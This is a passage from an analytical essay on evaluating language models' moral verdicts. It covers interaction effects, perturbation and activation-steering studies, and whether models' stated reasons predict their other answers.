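An evaluator who starts from the anchor and changes one feature at a time finds that replacing cash with goods makes no difference and that replacing the assistant with the company lowers the rate by 0.05. She concludes that neither feature matters much and predicts a rate of about 0.90 when the company loses a pair of headphones, but the actual rate is 0.30. If she had started from that case, she would have found that changing either feature raises the rate by at least 0.60, and concluded that both matter a lot.

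Each conclusion is correct for the pairs it was drawn from. This model requires the customer to return the extra if it is cash, if an employee would pay for it, or both. The average effects are 0.35 for who bears the loss and 0.30 for cash, but no pair in the table differs by close to either amount. The *interaction*, the amount by which the effect of one feature changes with the other, describes the table better. Cash adds 0.60 when the company pays and nothing when the employee does, so the interaction is 0.60, compared with 0.01 in the earlier table.

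Philosophers ran into the same problem with pairs of imaginary cases. In James Rachels's 1975 example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones intends to do the same, but finds that the boy has slipped and is already drowning, so he just watches. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels inferred that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

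Shelly Kagan's *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) criticizes this kind of inference for assuming that a feature that makes a difference in one case must make the same difference in every case. That would be true if each feature added a fixed amount to an act's moral status, but Kagan denies that features have to combine by addition. Killing might be worse than letting die in most cases but no worse in self-defence, when one may either kill an attacker or let them die. The bathtub case might be another exception.

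An evaluator reasons as Rachels did if they find that cash and goods get the same verdict when the assistant pays, and infer that the form of the gain is irrelevant. If moral features can interact, as Kagan argues, then an interaction in a model's verdicts doesn't by itself show that the model is inconsistent or mistaken. The verdicts in the table above even pass the a fortiori test that lawyers apply to precedents, since adding a reason for returning the extra never makes "must return it" less likely.

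Some interactions depend on the scale used to measure the effects. A rate of 0.95 has almost no room to rise, so a model could become more inclined to require the return of cash with little change in the rate. Statisticians often use log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper limit. On that scale, the effect of cash in the earlier table is 0.50 when the assistant pays and 0.17 when the company does, so features that looked additive interact. In the later table, the effects are 0 and about 3.0, and the interaction appears on both scales. Evaluators should therefore be cautious about small interactions when rates are near 0 or 1.

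When every feature is crossed, each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of cases, so five features need 32 cases for each story. A rule that needs fewer cases is to cross the assumed feature only with the differences between anchor and target that seem most likely to matter, and always to test the target itself instead of predicting its verdict from single changes to the anchor.

### Changes that should make no difference

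Shaw and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and three much smaller models. Some of their cases were easy dilemmas, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. When an unpleasant anecdote came first, the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the action that follows the moral rule fell by more than 30 percentage points on average. That figure, which appears in the study's abstract, compares the anecdote with no anecdote. Compared with a neutral anecdote, the largest average drop in any model was a little over 10 points. Every kind of anecdote, even a pleasant one, made Llama less likely to follow the rule, so most of its drop has little to do with unpleasantness.

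The content of the anecdote mattered more in another test, which asked whether everyday actions were good, acceptable or wrong. Qwen3-4B was over 20 points more likely to answer "wrong" with an unpleasant anecdote than with no anecdote, and over 15 points more likely than with a neutral one. The average anecdote was about 16 times as long as the average description of the action. GPT-4.1's answers did not change significantly on these questions or on 250 quarrels from Reddit, although unpleasant anecdotes made it less likely to follow the rule in the easy dilemmas.

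Some of these shifts may come from a misreading of the question. When Shaw and colleagues turned on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode, the effects shrank but did not disappear. In one case, the model reasoned that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and influenced the decision. That anecdote is relevant if the model is predicting what someone will do, but not if it is judging what they should do. An evaluator can reduce this ambiguity by asking what the customer should do. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger for two of them.

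Si and colleagues gave both versions of each GAMA-Bench conflict to ten models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their results concern blame and tone more than verdicts. Another model, Gemini-3-Pro, counted punitive and sympathetic words in each answer, estimated how much of the answer lectured the narrator, and recorded whether it put all the blame on the narrator. In the conflicts between couples, the ten models put all the blame on male narrators 23 percentage points more often than on female narrators. The gap was 22 points for GPT-5.4 (90% against 68%) and ranged from 7.5 for Kimi-2.5 to 37 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. In public conflicts, where only the narrator's gender changed, the average gap was 6 points.

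The smaller figure better estimates the effect of the narrator's gender alone, though only in public conflicts. The rest of the gap between couples might come from the victim's gender or the relationship. Si and colleagues collected one answer per prompt, but they report average gaps. Chance variation favours neither gender, so it mostly averages out over hundreds of pairs. Collecting one answer per prompt would be a serious weakness if they had reported a flip rate.

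Gemini-3-Pro might also have scored answers to men more harshly, since an answer that mentions "your girlfriend" usually reveals the narrator's gender. Si and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4, and 97.5% of the gaps were in the same direction. This is only partly reassuring, because GPT-5.4 was also harsher on men when it gave advice. Better evidence comes from three people who compared 200 pairs of answers without being told the narrator's gender. Their majority judgment matched the automatic scores on 76% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the measure.

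Saim and Jiang added emotions to the narrator's account, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" and the same sentence with "remorse" in place of "joy". Seven models rated the act's acceptability from 1 to 7. Across 4,678 acts on which people tend to disagree, positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's average rating by 1.21 points and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.1 were 0.12 and 0.24.

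Saim and Jiang also report that emotions reversed moral judgments in up to 20% of cases. That figure comes from the ETHICS families, each of which has two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. When they added a negative emotion, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims higher on average than the reasonable ones in 20% of the families. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, the share was 3% to 4% with either kind of emotion. The order of two averages can also reverse by chance when they are close, so these reversals need their own noise floor.

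Negative emotions raised Qwen-3-30B's ratings by only 0.15 points on average, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so many individual ratings rose or fell substantially. Some of this variation followed a pattern, since the models rated acts as more acceptable with remorse and less acceptable with relief.

It is doubtful whether the models should have ignored these emotions. Someone who acts with remorse seems to recognise harm to others, and one of the study's sentence patterns, "Out of anger, I ...", states a motive, which matters in many moral theories. An evaluator's bridge claim that the emotion is irrelevant is therefore weak here.

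Saim and Jiang compare the models with four people, who rated 100 of the acts. Positive emotions raised the people's average rating by 0.20 and negative ones by 0.25, whereas in most models the two had opposite effects. But this sample is very small, and one person rated acts 0.85 points higher when the narrator expressed a negative emotion. Each person also rated all three versions of an act and could have noticed that only the emotion had changed, whereas the models rated each version separately.

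### Changes that should move the verdict

Directional tests also detect a model that gives every case the same verdict. Sauter and Schirmer's test, Contextual MoralChoice, uses 302 dilemmas from the survey by Scherrer, Shi and colleagues in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. They add context of up to three kinds, each of which should make breaking the rule more attractive. One stresses the good that breaking the rule would do, another vividly describes the victims' suffering, and the third makes the beneficiary a friend or relative. They ask each of 22 models about every version 60 times, using three question formats and both orders of the options.

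Context made nearly all the models more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Stressing the consequences had the largest effect on average. Turning on reasoning mode for two models changed the effects by at most 1.5 points, except that the effect of stressing consequences on Qwen3-8B fell from 17.5 to 11.6 points.

Sauter and Schirmer also report flip rates, along with the share of dilemmas in which the model originally broke the rule between 40% and 60% of the time. Models with more of these borderline dilemmas flipped more often. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few of them but still flipped often, so context changed some fairly firm verdicts.

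They conclude that context adds roughly the same amount to a model's rate of rule-breaking however inclined the model is to follow rules. When they plotted each model's average rate with context against its average rate without it, the fitted lines had slopes close to 1. Because these are averages for whole models, they don't show that context adds the same amount in every dilemma. Making the beneficiary a friend or relative raised rule-breaking by 15.7 points in dilemmas about depriving someone of pleasure, but by only 2.7 points in dilemmas about deception. We would expect such a difference if Kagan is right and the models' verdicts reflect it, although the dilemmas differ in other ways too. Sauter and Schirmer never combined two kinds of context in one dilemma, so they can't say whether suffering matters more when the victim is a relative.

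The expected direction of these effects comes from psychology rather than ethics. People are more willing to break rules for their families, but a strictly impartial judge would rightly give the same verdict whether or not family was involved. Passing this test shows that context affects a model's judgments in the same way it affects people's.

To compare people with the models, Sauter and Schirmer asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma, as the models did. All three kinds of context made people more willing to break the rule, by 12.2 points for relationships, 10.5 for suffering and 8.3 for consequences. This order is roughly the reverse of the models', but the margins of error overlap so much that the order for people is uncertain. People's judgments also shifted a great deal in dilemmas that contained an explicit command, such as a military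 order to stand down while civilians were in danger, while the models' judgments hardly changed.

Sauter and Schirmer then measured how often each model agreed with the people surveyed about the original dilemmas, and whether the dilemmas in which context most affected the model were also those in which context most affected people. The second measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and people rank the dilemmas in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

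| Model | Agreement on original dilemmas | Consequences | Suffering | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with people on half of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes on only 35%, but OpenHermes better matched how people's verdicts shifted when the dilemmas changed. The study concludes that a model can agree with people about a case without agreeing about what would change the verdict.

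The conclusion is surely right, but the survey is too small to show how common this is. If the 132 people were split evenly among the four versions, about 33 saw each one, so the measured shift for a single dilemma has a standard error of up to 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a model whose judgments shifted exactly as people's do would correlate poorly with such noisy figures. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only 6 of the study's 66 do.

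The invented tables show the same point without a survey. In both, 95% of the time, the model requires the customer to return cash that the assistant would otherwise have to replace, so testing only that case would make the two models look alike. They differ most when the company gives too much change, with one model requiring the customer to return the excess 40% of the time and the other 90%.

### Changing the model from the inside

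Changing the text shows that something in it affects the verdict. Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can also change those calculations without changing the text. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*, which the later layers use. In *activation steering*, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called the *steering vector*, to one layer's activations.

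Sauter and Schirmer did this with Llama-3.1-8B. For each dilemma in a training set, they computed the difference between the model's activations at the end of the prompt with and without the added context. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the context had made the model more likely to break the rule and none to those in which it hadn't. They then added the resulting vector, multiplied by a strength *α* between −5 and 5, to the model's activations while it answered 32 new dilemmas. When the model was given context, positive strengths made it even more likely to break the rule, and negative strengths cancelled or reversed the context's effect. The model's scores on general tests fell by only 1 to 3 points.

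They describe this as controlling how sensitive the model is to context, but their figures allow a simpler explanation. They also steered the model on the original dilemmas, without context. The table gives their fitted lines for the change in the rate of rule-breaking, always relative to the original dilemma without steering. The last column is the difference between the two lines.

| Context | Steering with context | Steering without context | Difference |
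|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 0.089 + 0.022*α* | −0.006 + 0.025*α* | 0.095 − 0.003*α* |
| Suffering | 0.024 + 0.026*α* | −0.011 + 0.028*α* | 0.035 − 0.002*α* |
| Relationship | 0.058 + 0.017*α* | −0.005 + 0.020*α* | 0.063 − 0.003*α* |

The last column barely depends on *α*. Steering the model in the same way on every dilemma would change how often it breaks rules overall, but adding context would make about as much difference as before. At a strength of −5, the effect of stressing the consequences would be 0.110 instead of 0.095. The vector would produce these lines whether it represents the context, so that adding it imitates the context and subtracting it removes it, or simply pushes the model towards breaking rules.

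Crossed designs can also help separate features in a model's activations. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked for a difference in activations between questions that mention a moral rule and questions that mention outcomes. Shi used equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable acts with each kind of question, because if most of the rule questions had concerned forbidden acts, a direction for "rule" might really have been one for "forbidden". In three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, Shi found one direction that varied with the kind of question and another that varied with the verdict, with almost no correlation between them.

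Shi also compared the steering vector with random ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector for the kind of question moved the log-odds of "acceptable" by 1.7 on average, while two random vectors of the same length moved them by 0.8 and 0.6. So the direction matters, but each random vector still had more than a third of the steering vector's effect. Without this comparison, a steering result can look more specific than it is.

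It's less clear what Shi's vector represents. On 32 newly worded questions, a classifier using the activations identified the kind of question 59% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. A simple keyword search was right 75% of the time. The activations may mostly reflect the phrasing of the questions that Shi used to find the vector.

The choice of comparison cases can rule out some of these alternatives. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 models represent five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In part of the work, they compared breaches of each concern with breaches of convention written in the same format. This should largely cancel out whatever the model represents about rule-breaking in general. The vectors for context lacked this precaution. They report that steering along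 the directions they found shifts the models' judgments about the corresponding concern in predictable ways.

An evaluator with access to a model's activations could use the same method on the shop cases. Using only stories about excess change, she would take the difference in activations between cases where the assistant pays and cases where the company pays. She would then add that difference to the model's activations while it judges the headphones case. If this made the model more likely to answer "must return it", and a random vector or one for the difference between cash and goods had a smaller effect, she would have evidence that the model uses the same internal representation of who bears the loss in both cases. Matching verdicts alone can't show that, because the model might reach them in unrelated ways.

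## Whether a model's stated reason predicts its other answers

An evaluator can ask a language model why it answered that the customer must return the change. Suppose the model replies, "because she gained from someone else's mistake". This is its stated feature, and the evaluator can use it in place of the feature she assumed. She predicts the model's answer about the headphones from this stated feature, then checks whether the prediction was right.

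Suppose the model says "She must return it because she gained from a mistake," and the evaluator wrongly predicts its verdict in another case where someone gains from a mistake. There are three possible causes. The stated reason may be false, because the model's verdicts don't depend on the mistake at all. It may be true but incomplete, because the mistake affects the verdict only under some further condition, such as the item being easy to return. Or the evaluator may have read too much into the statement, which gives a reason in one case and doesn't mean that everyone who gains from a mistake must give up the gain.

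### Predicting answers from an explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines *counterfactual simulatability* as how well a model's explanation lets a reader predict its answers to new questions. The reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation. For each new question, the reader then either predicts the model's answer or decides that the explanation doesn't give enough information to predict it.

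Chen and colleagues compute two scores from the questions on which she can make a prediction. *Precision* is the share of her predictions that are right. With *n* such questions, and with *h*ᵢ for her prediction and *o*ᵢ for the model's actual answer to question *i*, it is

precision = (number of questions where *h*ᵢ = *o*ᵢ)/*n*

*Generality* is how varied those questions are. If α(*i*, *j*) is the similarity of two questions on a scale from 0 to 1, then

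generality = 1 − (average of α(*i*, *j*) over all pairs of different questions)

The simplest of the three similarity measures ignores common words such as "do" and divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both.

In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model answers "yes" because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would then expect the model to answer "yes" for starfish too. If it answers "no", it is right, since starfish mostly crawl, but its explanation led the reader to predict the wrong answer.

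Suppose she also predicts "yes" for salmon, seals and sharks, and the model gives that answer for all three. The explanation doesn't settle whether camels swim, so that question isn't counted. Three of her four predictions are right, so precision is 3/4. Any two of the four questions share the word "swim" and contain three different words between them, so their similarity is 1/3 and generality is 2/3. If the explanation had been "dolphins swim by beating their tails", she could have made predictions only about dolphins. Her precision might have been perfect, but "Do young dolphins swim?" and "Do bottlenose dolphins swim?" have a similarity of 1/2, so generality would have been lower.

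The word "all" rules out unstated conditions, so the explanation about aquatic animals seems to misdescribe the model's answers. But the model may not classify starfish as aquatic animals. In that case its answers are consistent, and they look inconsistent only because the reader assumed that it does. Chen and colleagues anticipated this problem. They told readers to predict only what the explanation entails and to fill gaps from their own knowledge, because questioning the model about every new case would take too long. An evaluator with a single puzzling case has time to ask the model whether starfish are aquatic animals.

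Chen and colleagues told readers to infer only what a model's explanation entails, because readers otherwise disagreed about which of the model's other answers it predicted. In one case, a model answered that monkeys don't outlive humans and gave both lifespans as the reason. Some readers thought this showed how the model would answer whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it would compare lifespans again. Others thought it didn't, because the explanation didn't mention turtles or sharks. Even under the stricter instructions, readers agreed only moderately about questions of fact.

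### The results of 2023

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models. On yes-or-no factual questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. It then answered that pork belly is not hard to find in Casablanca.

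Whether a model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards made no clear difference to precision. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had a correlation of only about 0.02 with precision, although the raters' correlation with one another was about 0.38. An evaluator therefore can't use plausibility to pick out the explanations that best predict a model's other answers.

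Both models are now old, so these percentages are of historical interest. To check that the score could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, which shows that a bad explanation misleads readers. But no reader made predictions without an explanation, so the study doesn't show that an ordinary one is better than none.

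### Longer answers

Many questions people ask language models don't have yes-or-no answers. A reader can't predict the exact wording of a news summary, for example, but can predict some of what it will mention. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore split each explanation into small units, such as "mention the key event" and "include quotations". A new article counts as a test if it contains everything the explanation refers to, and precision is the share of the units that appear in the model's summary of that article. They did the same for medical questions, using the patient's details and the suggested next steps as units.

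When people scored GPT-4 Turbo's explanations, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the answer. Generality was about 0.5 for the summaries and 0.20 to 0.26 for the medical suggestions. Precision was also higher for summaries in an automated comparison that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that language models give better explanations of their answers on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones.

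I think the difference has simpler causes. The prompts required abstract explanations of summaries, which made the explanations general. Most news summaries mention the key event anyway, so a reader could predict that without an explanation. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into units.

The medical score also penalises models for responding to new facts. In the researchers' example, a user who gets chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up and exercise more gently. If he adds that he has started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell him to stop taking it. The original symptoms remain, so the score would count the changed advice against the first explanation. A court would call this distinguishing the earlier case by a new factor. The first explanation was incomplete, as any short explanation of medical advice must be, but the second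 answer doesn't show that it was false.

### Comparing with no explanation at all

A reader can often predict a model's answer without reading its stated reason. On yes-or-no questions she will be right about half the time by guessing, and more often if she knows the subject and the model usually answers correctly. Suppose a model answers "must return it" in 90% of cases about mistakes in shops. A reader who always predicts "must return it" has a precision of 90%, whatever reason the model gave. If another reader uses the stated reason and also scores 90%, the reason hasn't improved her predictions over that baseline.

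Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured how well people predict a model's answers with and without its explanations. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer to it, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They predicted again after seeing GPT-4's explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Each rate has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, so the gain could well be chance. The participants' confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

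Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and language models make these predictions, but their evidence is much stronger for language models. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points when a weaker language model was the reader and 15 points when a stronger one was. Part of that gain may come from letting the language models decline to predict, while people had to guess. That would explain why, without explanations, the weaker model scored 40.5%, which is below chance, on a kind of follow-up question where people scored 76%. The language model's predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, so it is a poor substitute for a human reader.

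The participants' notes show how explanations helped and misled them. Participants did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. They got stuck when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned, as one would expect if the stated reason was incomplete. Some also changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. One of them read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth think these participants relied on a plausible detail that didn't determine the model's answer to the follow-up.

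An evaluator can make the baseline less of a problem by choosing cases where the stated reason changes her prediction. Suppose a model's explanation is "what matters is whether an employee has to pay". For a self-checkout machine that gives too much change, she would now predict "may keep it" instead of "must return it". If the model answers "may keep it", the explanation has improved her prediction.

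### Written reasons against measured influences

Evaluators can also change the text and see how the answer changes, which shows what influenced it without asking the model for a reason. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared how well the two approaches predict a model's answers. Three small models read encyclopedia passages and answered questions about them. GPT-5-mini, another language model, predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, first without an explanation and then with one.

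The models wrote some of the explanations themselves, either before or after answering. For the others, a program altered parts of the passage to find which ones most affected the answer, and Hong and Roth turned its results into sentences of the form "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the gain over no explanation, in percentage points, for 1,204 pairs of questions.

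| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The models' reasoning before the answer appears to be the best guide, but most of the gain also appears when predicting other models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted those of the other two models. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. That fact helps predict that any careful reader will decline to say when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded.

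An evaluator therefore also needs a baseline in which the reader gets a different model's explanation. If Claude's reason for returning the change predicts GPT's verdicts as well as it predicts Claude's, the reason may be a good account of the ethics of shopping, but the evaluator learns little from it about what is specific to Claude.

### Applying a concept and recognising it later

Even a sincere and complete reason predicts a model's other answers poorly if the model applies the reason's terms differently from case to case. Suppose a model gives the reason that the customer must return the change because "a named person bears the loss". To predict its verdict on the headphones, the evaluator needs to know whether the model will count the warehouse worker who packed them as a named person who bears the loss.

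Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) test this kind of stability in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They ask a model to produce something with a given property, such as an example of a concept, and then ask the same model whether its output has that property. They don't need to know the right answer, because they compare the model only with itself. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, including that it is clearly marked. When asked to check the list, it answered that the line didn't have all of those attributes.

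They ran 12 such tests on ten models, with 3,951 trials covering 491 concepts. Because some tests are easier to pass by guessing, they rescale the rate of agreement:

adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance)/(1 − chance)

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples of a concept, but 0.40 when they rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answered it.

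The lowest average, −0.08, came from a test of whether models can tell when their own reasoning is incomplete. Each model had to answer a question correctly while leaving out a step that the answer depends on, then say whether anything was missing. The models recognised the gap in about 46% of trials, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Either they often left out nothing essential, or they often failed to notice the omission. In either case, an evaluator can't rely on a model's assurance that it has given its full reason.

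These scores also depend on how readily a model answers "yes". In all four tests about reasons, "yes" is the consistent answer, so a model that always gave it would score perfectly. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency. An evaluator could separate the two by including complete explanations, for which the right answer to "Is this reasoning incomplete?" is "no".

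Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared the scores with how often each model repeats medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy on medical exam questions. The result is tentative because there were only ten models (*p* = 0.036), and it weakens substantially without the test of incomplete reasoning. A model's consistency about a concept also did not predict how many mistakes it made about that concept.

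### Reasons for moral verdicts

Studies of moral reasons have mostly sorted them into types instead of using them to predict verdicts. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. Language models acting as judges then classified the replies using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. They placed 86% of the replies in the two highest stages, compared with about 20% for human adults.

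Kasat and colleagues also compared the stage of each model's reasoning with the stage that its chosen action seemed to fit. Overall, the two were fairly closely associated (Cramér's V of 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave reasons from a higher stage than their actions seemed to fit. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling" and describe it as a logical inconsistency.

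That conclusion is too strong, because Kohlberg's stages describe the reasons for a choice rather than the choice itself. A man might refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison or because he thinks everyone should respect property. No human raters checked the judges' classifications. Kasat and colleagues also concede that their interpretation may be circular, since companies train models to use the kind of language that Kohlberg's highest stages describe.

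The study does show why many moral explanations are hard to test. If a model appeals to human dignity, a reader can't tell whether it will approve of stealing the drug, because both answers are compatible with that reason. Such a broad reason yields few predictions from which to calculate precision. An evaluator should ask follow-up questions, such as whose dignity is at stake and what would violate it, until the reason rules out at least one answer.

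*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) sorts reasons more finely. In each of its 640 cases, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model has to choose which of two groups to save. Each group has one to five people, who differ in age, gender, fitness or social status. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the reasons in each answer using 16 types. Half of the types are consequentialist (about outcomes, such as saving the most lives) and half are deontological (about duties or rights, such as treating everyone as equal). The labels agreed fairly well with human ones (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

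Every model gave relatively more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size, and relatively more deontological ones when the groups were the same size. The contrast was greater in more capable models. This could mean that the models have two principles and switch between them. If so, a model's reason in one case would be little help in predicting its answer in the other.

But a single principle could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks every life counts equally will save five people rather than one, and will have no preference between one person and another. If asked for reasons, she will mention numbers in the five-person case and equality in the other. A rule with a condition, such as "save the most people, and if the numbers are equal, choose at random", gives the same results. The reason "it saves more lives" can't apply when the groups are the same size, so some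 of the shift was inevitable.

The model's choices could help decide between these interpretations. If a model explains that a boy's life and an elderly man's are equally valuable, but saves the boy in 95 of 100 samples with the order of the options balanced, its explanation is a false or badly incomplete account of its choices. Cases that set the number of lives saved against another consideration would also help. A model that follows the conditional rule will save two criminals over one doctor. A model that saves the doctor over two criminals because of her future patients, but saves five criminals over the doctor, is weighing numbers against other benefits, so no rule that puts numbers first describes its choices.

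The study also found that models gave mostly deontological reasons when they reasoned before deciding, and shifted towards consequentialist ones when they decided first and explained afterwards. This shift is harder to explain by a condition in the principle, because the cases were the same. One innocent explanation is that models cover considerations on both sides when they reason in advance, but mention only those that support their choice when they justify it. Even so, an evaluator who holds a model to its stated reason should record whether she asked for it before or after the decision, and keep to the same order in every case.

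### Finding the cause of a failed prediction

Suppose the model explains that the customer must return the change "because she gained from a mistake", but answers "may keep them" about the headphones. The evaluator should first check that the explanation predicted the opposite verdict. She can show it to several people who haven't seen the model's other answers and ask them to choose "must return them", "may keep them" or "can't tell". If most of them choose "can't tell", the evaluator read too much into the explanation. She can avoid this problem by asking the model for a rule that covers all customers instead of a reason about this one.

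If the readers agree with her, she should test whether the mistake affects the model's verdicts. She can replace it with a deliberate gift in both the case about the change and the one about the headphones. If either verdict changes, the stated reason is at least partly true, and some other feature of the headphones case explains the mismatch. If neither verdict changes, the reason may still be true, because another feature may have been enough to produce the same verdict. She has to remove that feature too before concluding that the stated one has no effect.

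An incomplete reason isn't necessarily a fault, since nobody can list every condition on which a judgment depends. It matters more whether the model can state the missing condition before the evaluator mentions the headphones. To test this, she can first ask which changes to the original case would alter the verdict. If the model lists "returning it takes a lot of effort," a reader could have predicted its answer about the headphones. If it adds this condition only after she points out the mismatch, it has revised its earlier reason, much as Horty and Mullins describe courts rewriting the ground of an earlier decision.

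However, each exception added to the list removes cases in which a reader can make a prediction. In the 2023 study, readers could make predictions for fewer than 60% of the factual questions, even though language models had written new questions to fit each explanation. The evaluator should therefore report the share of cases in which readers can make a prediction, along with precision. If adding exceptions raises precision from 80% to 90% but cuts the number of cases covered from 50 to 10, the reader makes 9 correct predictions instead of 40.

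## When the model relies on a different feature from the one assumed

Suppose a language model always tells customers to return a gain from a mistake if a particular person would otherwise bear the loss, and always lets them keep it if a company would. An evaluator who thinks the mistake is what matters will see the model require one customer to return her excess change and let another keep his second pair of headphones, and will record a contradiction. This error, *false inconsistency*, occurs because the model consistently relies on a different feature from the one she assumed.

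She can also make the opposite error, *false consistency*. Suppose she tests the same model on excess change in a café, a bakery and a market, and in every story an assistant or stallholder has to make up the loss. The model answers "must return it" each time, and she concludes that it objects to gaining from mistakes. But every story combined a mistake with a personal loss, so she cannot tell which one the model relies on. It would answer differently about a bank's error in a customer's favour, where no individual has to make up the loss.

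Both errors can occur whether she expects the verdict to stay the same or to change.

| | Operative feature unchanged | Operative feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed feature unchanged | Same verdict, which she credits to the assumed feature (false consistency) | Different verdict, which she records as a contradiction (false inconsistency) |
| Assumed feature changed | Same verdict, which she records as a failure to respond (false inconsistency) | Different verdict, which she credits to the assumed feature (false consistency) |

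People look for an explanation when two verdicts clash but seldom when they agree, so false consistency is likely to go unnoticed for longer.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. In his example, a dinner guest declines the last apple in a basket but would have taken one if there had been two. By the usual tests this is inconsistent, since adding a second apple shouldn't make her want the first. But her choices make sense if she follows a rule of never taking the last apple.

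Unless the model judged exactly the same text both times, then, any mismatch might have an explanation that the evaluator hasn't thought of.

### Why more cases may not help

Testing more cases isn't enough to identify the feature the model relies on. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out, shows why. Goodman defines a thing as *grue* if someone examines it before some time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. If a gemmologist examines many emeralds before *t* and all are green, they are all grue too. Her observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses make different predictions about the first emerald she examines after *t*. She could invent endless predicates of this kind, each with its own prediction.

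Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. He defined *bleen* as the reverse, blue if examined before *t* and otherwise green, and pointed out that someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green". He thought we prefer "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it, or words that apply to the same things, in many more past predictions.

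Entrenchment gives the evaluator a sensible place to start. People have long argued about mistakes and losses, so she should consider those before the length of the customer's name. But a model may have learned a regularity in its training text that people have no word for. The problem also arises with ordinary predicates as well as invented ones, since "gain from a mistake" and "gain at a person's expense" fitted her three stories equally well.

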